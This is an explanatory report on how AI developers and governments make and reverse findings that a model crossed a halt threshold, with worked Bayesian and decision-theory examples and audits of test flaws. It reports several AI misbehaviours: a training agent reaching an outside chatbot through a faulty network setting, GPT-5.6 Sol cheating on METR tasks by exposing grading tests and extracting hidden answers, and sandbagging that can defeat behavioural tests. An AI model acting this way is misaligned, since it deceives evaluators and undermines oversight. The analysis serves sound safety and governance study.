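# Correcting false-positive findings that an AI model crossed a halt threshold

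## Halt thresholds and what counts as a false-positive finding

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many have published a safety framework, a document in which they commit to act once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. When a model crosses a threshold, the company must usually add safeguards, and at the highest thresholds it may have to stop work on the model until those safeguards exist. This required stop, whether to training, internal use or release, is called a halt. A company or government triggers a halt by making a threshold finding, which is a decision that the model has crossed, or may have crossed, the threshold.

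A false positive is a finding that a model crossed a halt threshold when it lacks the relevant capability, and a false negative is a finding that a model did not cross the threshold when it has that capability. A wrongful halt is one imposed or kept in force because of a false positive. A wrongful resumption is the lifting of a halt on a model that has the capability.

Developers have worried mostly about false negatives. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a description of common testing practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers may deliberately send too many models for further testing because missing a harmful ability is worse than running another test. This is sensible for tests but less obviously right for halts, which are much more disruptive. Anyone who wants to lift a halt needs some way to tell whether the finding behind it is mistaken or just inconvenient.

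### From a test score to a halt

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track three kinds of AI ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each kind has two thresholds. An ability reaches the High threshold if it significantly worsens existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

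A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools but given no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one whose owners have strengthened its defences. The second is that the model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

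Because "or" joins the two parts of the threshold, a full retraction has to address both. Evidence that a model cannot find zero-days across many critical systems rebuts only the first. The threshold also gives no numbers for "many", "hardened" or "critical", so two competent experts could disagree about whether the same exploit counts.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set beforehand, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached the level. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group weighs the scores with other information, including how robust the test methods were. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside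 evaluators. Its conclusion is a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If the finding is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

No score triggers a halt by itself, and a flawed score does not automatically make a finding false. One common flaw is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Testers can also misread a sound result. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model hunts for a piece of text that the organisers have hidden inside a vulnerable system. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these exercises capture only limited aspects of real cyber threats, so a high score on them is weak evidence about a hardened target. Trials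 of uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than without it, have a related problem because the organisers give participants a clear goal and a working laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to find.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Problems with it mostly cause false negatives, because weak elicitation hides ability. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Under its framework, readers have reason to distrust a low score on a retest, so a threshold finding based on test evidence is easier to make than to reverse.

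### Training, internal use and release

The stage at which a halt applies depends on the threshold. A High finding in cybersecurity requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A Critical finding extends the requirements to development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

OpenAI described the three stages separately in November 2026, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During training, the model works in an isolated environment without internet access. During internal use, employees give it real tasks, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. After release, outside customers can use it, and some will try to misuse it. A stop at one stage need not affect the others,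 so "the company paused the model" can refer to a halt in training, internal use or release.

Recent examples exist for each. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after limited use by staff revealed failures that tests before deployment had missed. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to withdraw two models it had released.

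OpenAI made the first two of these stops in response to what a model had done, not because of a capability threshold. A halt can also have more than one cause, and disproving a finding ends a halt only if the halt depended on that finding. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes a slowdown that included a two-week training pause to both a security breach caused by one of the company's models and early evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical. If the evidence about Astra had turned out to be wrong, the breach would still have been a reason to stop.

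### When "we cannot rule it out" is true of a harmless model

OpenAI first found, in August, that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it concluded that the model did meet the threshold, as reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). The first was a precautionary finding, which evaluators make because they cannot exclude the capability, while the second was a demonstrated finding, which rests on evidence that the capability is there.

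The two make different claims. Let p be the probability, on the evidence available, that the model has the capability. A demonstrated finding amounts to the claim that p is close to 1. A precautionary finding claims only that p exceeds some small tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the evidence puts p at 20%. Then the precautionary finding is correct, and yet four out of five models in that position would turn out to lack the capability. Those four are false positives, since the findings concern models that cannot do the dangerous thing, but nobody has blundered. (The numbers are only an illustration. OpenAI's August announcement put no figure on its doubt.)

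This is why it is hard to call a precautionary finding false. Later proof that the model is harmless does not contradict the statement "we could not rule it out in August". To show that the finding was mistaken when made, a critic has to show that the evaluators already had evidence in August that excluded the capability, or that clean tests then would have put p below the tolerance. Whether the halt should continue depends on what people know now, so a company may be obliged to end it even if the original finding was not a mistake.

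Errors in the evidence are likewise different from errors in the conclusion. If a model saw half the questions of a hacking test during training, its score is worthless, but the model may still be very good at hacking. Discovering the contamination is therefore a reason to test again, not to resume the halted work. The conclusion can also be wrong when the evidence is sound. Testers can measure skill at capture-the-flag puzzles correctly, and experts can still wrongly infer from the result that the model would succeed against a hardened target. A flaw in the evidence removes a reason to believe the finding, but only further evidence about the model can establish that the finding is a false positive.

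### Four ways a halt can end

A halt can end with a correction, which is the withdrawal of a wrong finding. The finding may have been mistaken from the start, or it may have been a precaution that better evidence has since superseded. In either case, the model lacks the capability and so does not need the safeguards. The test or reasoning that went wrong should be reviewed, along with any other models the same test flagged. Lawyers have long considered how readily an authority should reopen its own decisions. Under the legal principle of finality, a decided matter stays decided unless a stated exception applies.

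A halt can end because someone has remedied the danger. The finding still stands, since the model can still do the dangerous thing, but the developer has put adequate safeguards in place. OpenAI's Critical rule describes this kind of ending, because the halt lasts until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI justified going ahead with Astra on broadly the same grounds. Unlike a correction, a remedy has to keep working for as long as the model is in use.

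The threshold may also change while the model stays the same. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards. Under the 2025 version, the test is instead whether the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This version also lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, must acknowledge it publicly, and must stay more protective than the rival. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting the framework again, now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There can be good reasons to redraw a threshold set when no model was near it, but redrawing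 it does not make a model any less capable.

Finally, the authority may give in to commercial pressure, political pressure or the threat of a lawsuit. This outcome is the hardest to document, because an authority that gives in has a strong incentive to describe what happened as one of the other three.

Official statements often fail to separate correcting a mistaken finding from remedying a real danger. When the US government lifted its June order, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the reported technique for getting round its safeguards had exposed no unique cyber ability, which reads like a correction. It also wrote that it had trained a new filter to block the technique, which is a remedy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had credited the company with working to "address risks" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), and he later spoke of ensuring the model's "alignment"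 with US interests (Bove, 2026). Each side had a reason to prefer its own version, since the government could describe a remedy without admitting a mistake and the company could describe a correction without admitting a danger. An outsider cannot tell from these statements whether the government lifted the order because the finding was wrong or because the danger had been fixed.

### Which halt rules exist in December 2026

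AI companies write most of the rules that tie a halt to a capability threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting release and eight for halting development. Six had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi firm. The count dates from December 2025, and at least OpenAI's policy has been under revision since.

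Legislation gives these promises some weight but does not set the thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework with thresholds they choose themselves. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices align with both.

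National governments can also stop a model with powers that predate capability thresholds. The June order against Anthropic was an export control directive, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig called an escalation in Washington's use of such controls in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. The government put softer pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Companies also stop voluntarily. Anthropic cited safety and security concerns when it delayed the first stage of training for its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

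Shared limits across companies or countries remain proposals. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing the frontier". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean controlling when developers may build AI above a specified capability level, and offered tentative rules for doing so in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for legislation that include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Mowshowitz (2026) went through these principles one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei still thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) disagreed on December 1 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part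 2"*, calling for a pause followed by negotiations with China.

Some proposals would change what counts as a false positive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a government-run project set its thresholds for reporting a capability well below its thresholds for pausing, which would leave time to check a worrying result before the project has to pause. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would drop capability as the main trigger and instead restrict training runs above a set amount of computation, partly because tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. Contaminated test questions cannot distort a measurement of computation, but a training run can exceed the limit and still produce a harmless model. The limit would also need regular revision as algorithms improve, and the proposal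 would use capability tests to guide those revisions.

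## Probability of error and the weighing of losses

When new evidence casts doubt on a threshold finding, the decision whether to lift the halt depends on the probability that the model has the capability and on the losses from each possible mistake. Nobody can measure these exactly for a new AI model, but even rough estimates make it possible to catch some common reasoning errors and see which unknowns matter most.

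### How often a positive result is right

Suppose a company will halt a model's release if the model does well on a hacking test. Before the test, evaluators think there is a 5% chance that the model has the dangerous capability. Statisticians call this starting estimate the prior. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that 90% of models with the capability test positive. Its false-positive rate is 5%, meaning that 5% of models without the capability also test positive. (All these figures are illustrative.)

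Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would have the capability, and 45 of those would test positive. The other 950 would lack it, but about 47 of them would test positive too. A positive result is therefore right about 45 times in 92, or 49% of the time. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

probability after a positive = (prior × sensitivity) / (prior × sensitivity + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

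A 5% false-positive rate means that 5% of harmless models are wrongly flagged. Harmless models are so common in this example that these errors outnumber the correct detections, so a positive finding is less than 50% likely to be right, not 95%.

The answer also depends heavily on the prior. A positive result raises a prior of 1% to only 15%, but raises a prior of 20% to 82%. Few models have come near the highest thresholds, so evaluators have no long record from which to calculate a prior. A rate based on older models would probably be too low for a newer, more capable one.

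Companies also run many tests. If a harmless model takes ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Suppose all ten tests look for the same capability, and the company announces only that at least one was positive. The probability that the model has the capability is then about 12%, not 49%. Anyone reviewing a threshold finding needs to see the negative results as well as the positive ones.

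### When to lift a halt

Let p again be the probability, on current evidence, that the model has the capability. Let H be the loss from permanently halting a model that lacks it, and R the loss from a wrongful resumption. If the company lifts the halt, its expected loss is p × R. If it keeps the halt, its expected loss is (1 − p) × H. Keeping the halt is the better choice when the first figure is larger, which happens when

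p > H / (H + R)

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule for deciding whether to deploy a model. The cut-off H/(H + R) also gives a principled value for the "small tolerance" behind a precautionary finding. If a wrongful resumption is five times as bad as a wrongful halt, the cut-off is 16.7%, and if it is fifty times as bad, about 2%.

Suppose the company retests the model and the result is negative. A model with the capability tests negative 10% of the time, and one without it 95% of the time, so the result lowers the odds that the model has the capability by a factor of about 9.5. The probability drops from 49% to about 9%. A second independent negative lowers it to about 1%.

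| Evidence so far | Probability of the capability | Decision if R = 5H | Decision if R = 50H |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | Release | Hold back |
| One positive | 49% | Halt | Halt |
| One positive, one negative | 9% | Lift | Keep |
| One positive, two independent negatives | 1% | Lift | Lift |
| Positive discarded as worthless, one negative | 0.6% | Lift | Lift |

Two people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about whether to lift the halt after one negative retest, because they differ on how bad it would be to lift it wrongly compared with keeping it wrongly. They do not need more data to settle this disagreement.

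The ratio also determines who has the burden of proof. When R is 50H, an untested model is too risky to release because the 5% prior is already above the 2% cut-off, so the company must show that the model is safe. When R is 5H, the untested model can be released unless someone produces evidence against it. Much of the disagreement about halts is probably about this ratio, although people usually argue about tests.

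The last row of the table shows why it matters how a finding goes wrong. A negative retest has to outweigh a sound positive result, but if contamination made the positive result worthless, evaluators can discard it and return to the prior. Most contamination leaves the result with some value. If leaked questions raised the test's false-positive rate from 5% to 30%, the positive result would still be weak evidence, and the probability that the model had crossed the threshold would be about 14%. A reviewer therefore has to show that the test was faulty and estimate how much the fault weakened it.

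### Retests that share a fault

These calculations assume that the tests err independently, which is often untrue. Two hacking tests may draw on the same public puzzles, so a model that saw the puzzles in training will do well on both. A second positive would raise the probability that the model crossed the threshold from 49% to 94% if the tests were independent, but only to 62% if half of the 5% false-positive rate comes from contamination that affects both tests.

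*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through this problem for police line-ups. It assumes that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It then adds a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from a 50% chance of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Beyond a certain point, further agreement makes guilt less likely, because a biased line-up better explains why so many witnesses agree. Even when only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

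Retests that clear a model have the same weakness. Suppose half of the retest's 10% miss rate comes from a fault common to every retest, such as tools too poor to bring out the model's full capabilities. The first negative still lowers the probability from 49% to 9%, but the second lowers it only to about 5%, rather than 1%, and it stays at about 5% however many negatives follow. With R at 50H, even a hundred negatives from the same retest would not give the company a good reason to lift the halt.

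It would be better to run a different kind of test, because one negative from a test with different tools, tasks and staff can be stronger evidence than many repetitions of the first. This matters most when R is very large. If R were 10,000 times H, the cut-off would be about 0.01%, and in theory five independent negatives would reach it. In practice, the evaluators would have to be almost certain that the five tests shared no fault, and it is hard to see how anyone could be.

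### How many failures show that a capability is absent

One failed attempt proves little, but evaluators can use repeated failures to put an upper limit on the model's true success rate. If that rate is e, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − e)^n. For a rate of 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 attempts, so after 299 straight failures evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For a rate of 0.1%, Kaur gives the figure as 2,995 attempts.

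*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a statistics paper that sets out the rule for runs of failures, stresses that an observed rate of zero is an estimate and does not prove that the true rate is zero. Whether 1% is low enough depends on the attack. Someone who can try an attack 100 times, with a 1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of 1% would be more reassuring for an attack that takes months to prepare and allows only one attempt.

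"95% confidence" also does not mean a 95% probability that the model lacks the capability. To apply the lifting rule, evaluators have to combine the failures with what they already believed. Suppose they initially put the probability that the model has the capability at 49%, and "having the capability" means succeeding at least 1% of the time, while harmless models never succeed. A run of 299 failures then lowers that probability to about 4.5%. This is low enough to lift the halt if R is 5H, but if R is 50H, lifting it would take 384 failures in total.

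Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, applied tests of this kind to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of an absent capability had too few trials to support the policy claims made for them. They also describe a sequential test, in which evaluators check the evidence as it comes in and stop once it is strong enough. When the capability really is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average, which would shorten a wrongful halt. The stopping rule has to be part of the design, because a clean batch is weaker evidence if the company kept starting new batches until it got one.

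The figure of 299 also assumes that the attempts are independent. Test writers often produce many variations on a few basic tasks, and a model that fails one variation will probably fail the others. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics. If the tasks come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 100 attempts give about as much information as 29 independent ones, so the company would need about 1,000 attempts to match 299 independent ones.

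To check whether the test could have detected the capability at all, Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. If that model also fails, the halted model's failures are very weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur says developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often the procedure succeeds on them. A company asking to lift a halt should have to publish that figure, because without it an outsider cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test is unable to detect it.

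The hardest assumption to check is that the model is trying. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, can fail a task 299,000 times as easily as 299 times. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that behavioural tests cannot always detect this. The proof describes an evaluator by the differences it can detect between inputs or between replies. A model that can detect at least the same differences can ignore some of them and answer exactly as a weaker model would. The evaluator then cannot distinguish the two models, even by pushing harder. Mahran concludes that any argument from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model is cooperating.

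The theorem covers perfect imitation, but real models may hide their abilities less well, and a more discerning evaluator may catch them. Mahran also discusses published work in which adding random noise to a model's weights exposed sandbagging. Still, the problem is especially awkward for a halted model, which has already tested positive once. If it later fails the same tasks under the same conditions, the evaluators should be able to explain the earlier success. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as contamination or a scoring error, or the model may be sandbagging on the retest.

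Official bodies are also cautious about negative results. Tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability in general, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Developers can also argue that a system is too weak to be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute considers this a good argument for systems with low capabilities, but has less confidence in it as test results approach a threshold. The argument is therefore least reliable for halted models, whose developers most need it, because those models are usually close to a threshold.

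### Irreversible mistakes and the value of waiting

The lifting rule treats the choice as final, but a company can also wait, learn more and decide later. Two economics papers from 1974 explain why this matters when one of the options is irreversible. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. An owner who preserves the land can still build on it next year, but can't easily restore it after building. If better information is coming, preserving the land has an extra benefit, because it leaves the owner free to act on what they learn. Claude Henry showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that people who ignore this benefit will choose the irreversible option too often.

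In the worked example, the probability after one negative retest is 9%. If R is 5H, the rule favours lifting the halt, at an expected loss of 0.45H. If the company first runs one more independent retest and follows the result, the expected loss from mistakes falls to about 0.09H, but the company also bears the loss from the delay if the model is harmless. Waiting is better as long as that loss is less than about 40% of H. So it can make sense to keep a halt for another month even when the evidence already favours lifting it.

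The same reasoning applies when evaluators discard a contaminated result and return to the 5% prior. If R is 5H, they could lift the halt immediately, but one clean retest would still be worthwhile as long as the loss from the delay was less than about 19% of H.

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, doing nothing and ordering another test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, a 1980 medical paper, derives two threshold probabilities between which further testing is worthwhile. If R is 5H and a retest costs nothing, one more retest could change the decision when the probability is between about 1% and 65%. Outside that range, the company should decide on the evidence it has or plan a longer series of tests.

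Waiting to lift the halt has extra value only if the company will learn something in the meantime. If nobody has scheduled a retest, keeping the halt only adds to the losses it causes.

A more serious objection is that a halt can also cause irreversible losses. A competitor may overtake the halted company and stay ahead, and key staff may leave. If the model would have helped to find a treatment, patients may die during the delay. In the example, another retest is no longer justified once the loss from the delay exceeds 40% of H, and estimates of H vary widely. Even a short halt could cause a loss that large if it came just before a rival's launch.

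Irreversibility alone does not favour a halt, because halting may also cause permanent losses. The company has to compare the size of the permanent losses on each side, which depends on what it would resume. It can restart training in an isolated environment and stop again if something goes wrong. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it cannot undo an attack that someone has already carried out. Once it has published a model's weights, it cannot get them back. A company with doubtful evidence can therefore resume the most reversible work first and keep the halt on release, provided that training is not itself the source of the danger.

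### The same weighing in drug approval

Drug regulators also have to weigh two kinds of mistake against each other. Approving a useless drug with side effects resembles a wrongful resumption, and rejecting an effective drug resembles a wrongful halt. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally limited the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what the limit should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

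They measured the loss from rejecting an effective drug by the severity of the disease, using data on deaths and disability. On their scale, pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They measured the loss from approving an ineffective drug by the average harm from medical treatment, which scored 0.07. Rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer was therefore about ten times as bad as approving an ineffective one, while for prostate cancer it was slightly less bad. They assumed that each drug had a 50% chance of working and then chose the trial size and pass mark that gave the lowest expected loss, counting harm to trial participants and the loss from delay.

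| Disease | Best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% false-positive threshold was thus far too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for some milder ones. In terms of the lifting rule, a regulator using these losses should approve a drug once the probability that it works exceeds about 9% for pancreatic cancer and about 58% for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal false-positive thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

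But the results depend heavily on the prior. When Montazerhodjat and Lo raised the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60%, the best limit rose from 27.9% to 51.2%. Few people could justify choosing one of these priors over the other for a new drug, let alone for a new AI model.

The prior can also change in response to the rule. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) points out that a looser approval standard encourages companies to test drugs they do not expect to work. If the limit is higher than the ratio of a trial's cost to the profit from approval, nearly all approved drugs could be ineffective. Something similar could happen with halts. If retests are cheap and lifting a halt is very profitable, companies will request retests of dangerous models as well as harmless ones, and some dangerous models will pass by luck. An authority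 could discourage this by limiting the number of retests or by counting every attempt, including failures.

Regulators have begun to accept this kind of reasoning. In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a prior with new data. The draft would let a drug company define success as a high enough probability that the drug works. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports that the company could drop the usual limit on false approvals if the FDA agreed. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, lists benefit-risk and decision-theoretic criteria as another option.

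Montazerhodjat and Lo could take both losses from national health statistics, but an authority deciding on an AI halt has no comparable statistics on wrongful resumptions, so it has to estimate R by judgement. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that an advisory board of patients, doctors, companies and others could estimate the losses, with officials making the final decision. For AI, it would help to publish such estimates before any model tests positive, when nobody yet knows whose model they will affect.

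The method can also be used in reverse, to infer from a regulator's decisions how it weighs the losses. In the worked example, a regulator that keeps a halt when the probability that the model crossed the threshold is 9%, with no further tests planned, is treating a wrongful resumption as at least ten times as bad as a wrongful halt. The regulator may well be right, but it should be willing to state and defend that ratio.

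## Audits of capability tests: contamination, scoring errors and poor proxies

Audits of earlier tests are the best guide to how much contamination or a scoring error weakens a finding. Auditors have mostly studied mathematics and programming tests, where answers are easy to check, so applying their results to tests of cyberattack or biological weapons capability takes some judgement. They have also found that faults can raise or lower a score, but a company under a halt has a strong incentive to look only for the faults that raised its model's score.

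### Contamination

Language models learn from text on the web, which includes many test questions and their answers. Developers try to filter these out of the training data, but a filter that looks for exact copies misses translations and paraphrases, so the model can still answer from memory.

Auditors can measure the effect of contamination by testing models on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the old ones. Many of the strongest models showed almost no drop.

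Writing matched questions is expensive, so auditors also compare a model's scores on existing questions published before and after its training cutoff. Higher scores on the older questions suggest contamination, although the newer questions may be harder.

Another check is to withhold information that a model would need unless it remembered the answer. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models a bug's written report without the code and asked which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy was 76% for projects in SWE-bench and 53% for projects outside it. Memory probably explains much of the gap, but this doesn't show that bug-fixing scores were 23 points too high, because the models may know these popular projects well without having seen the test, and finding the right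 file is only part of a repair.

On these figures, contamination is most likely to overturn a finding when the score was close to the pass mark. The halted model still exists, so evaluators can run it on fresh questions to measure how much contamination inflated its score, instead of relying on a figure from another test.

Contamination matters less when the memorised answer is dangerous in real use. If a model has memorised a working laboratory protocol for a toxin and repeats it on request, a novice can use it even if the model could not have invented it. A memorised solution to a hacking puzzle is much less useful to an attacker, because real targets have different flaws. Before discarding a contaminated result, a reviewer should therefore check whether the real task requires a new solution.

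### Cheating counted as success

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic tools. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

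METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

The three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. If a framework had set a halt threshold at 48 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended on the scoring rule.

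None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success overstates ability if the real task offers no such shortcut. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The best solution is to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

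METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below even the High threshold in that category. METR's conclusion was reasonable, but a long-term trend is poor evidence about a model that might be an exception to it. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

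METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer detected many cases of cheating by an earlier model, GPT-5, by reading its reasoning. Anyone reopening a finding that rests on automatic scores should therefore read a sample of the model's attempts.

Whether a run counts as evidence also depends on which capability the threshold covers. A model that breaks into its grader has shown some skill at hacking, even though it has not shown that it can do the programming task. A reviewer who removes such runs from a coding score should pass them on to whoever is assessing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

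### Wrong answer keys and uncertain difficulty

Scoring errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, audited FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. It found errors in 42% of the problems, and models' scores rose after it corrected them. A model that solves a problem loses the mark when the answer key is wrong. If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that solves 80% of the problems will score about 72%.

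In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues also found wrong answer keys in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Wrong keys can help detect contamination. A model that picks the key's wrong answer much more often than the other wrong answers has probably seen the key, unless the mistake is an easy one to make.

Corrections of this kind can change a finding that a model did not cross the threshold into a finding that it did. An authority that audits tests only when a halted company complains will therefore tend to miss errors that hid a capability.

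Time horizons also depend on uncertain estimates of how long each task takes a person. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for that uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, estimated at 11.3 hours, anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That is reassuring for forecasters but does not help much in deciding whether a model crossed a halt threshold, because that depends on the model's current horizon, which remains uncertain.

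The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An authority that sets a threshold in hours needs to know how much extra ability those hours represent.

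### A set-up error in the UK's network test

Evaluators can also give a model an advantage by accident. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The institute had planted a route for the attacker to find in an easier network used in April, but it planted none in this one. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards and let the models work without human help.

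Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But a configuration mistake had given the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. Although they had no login details, they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold.

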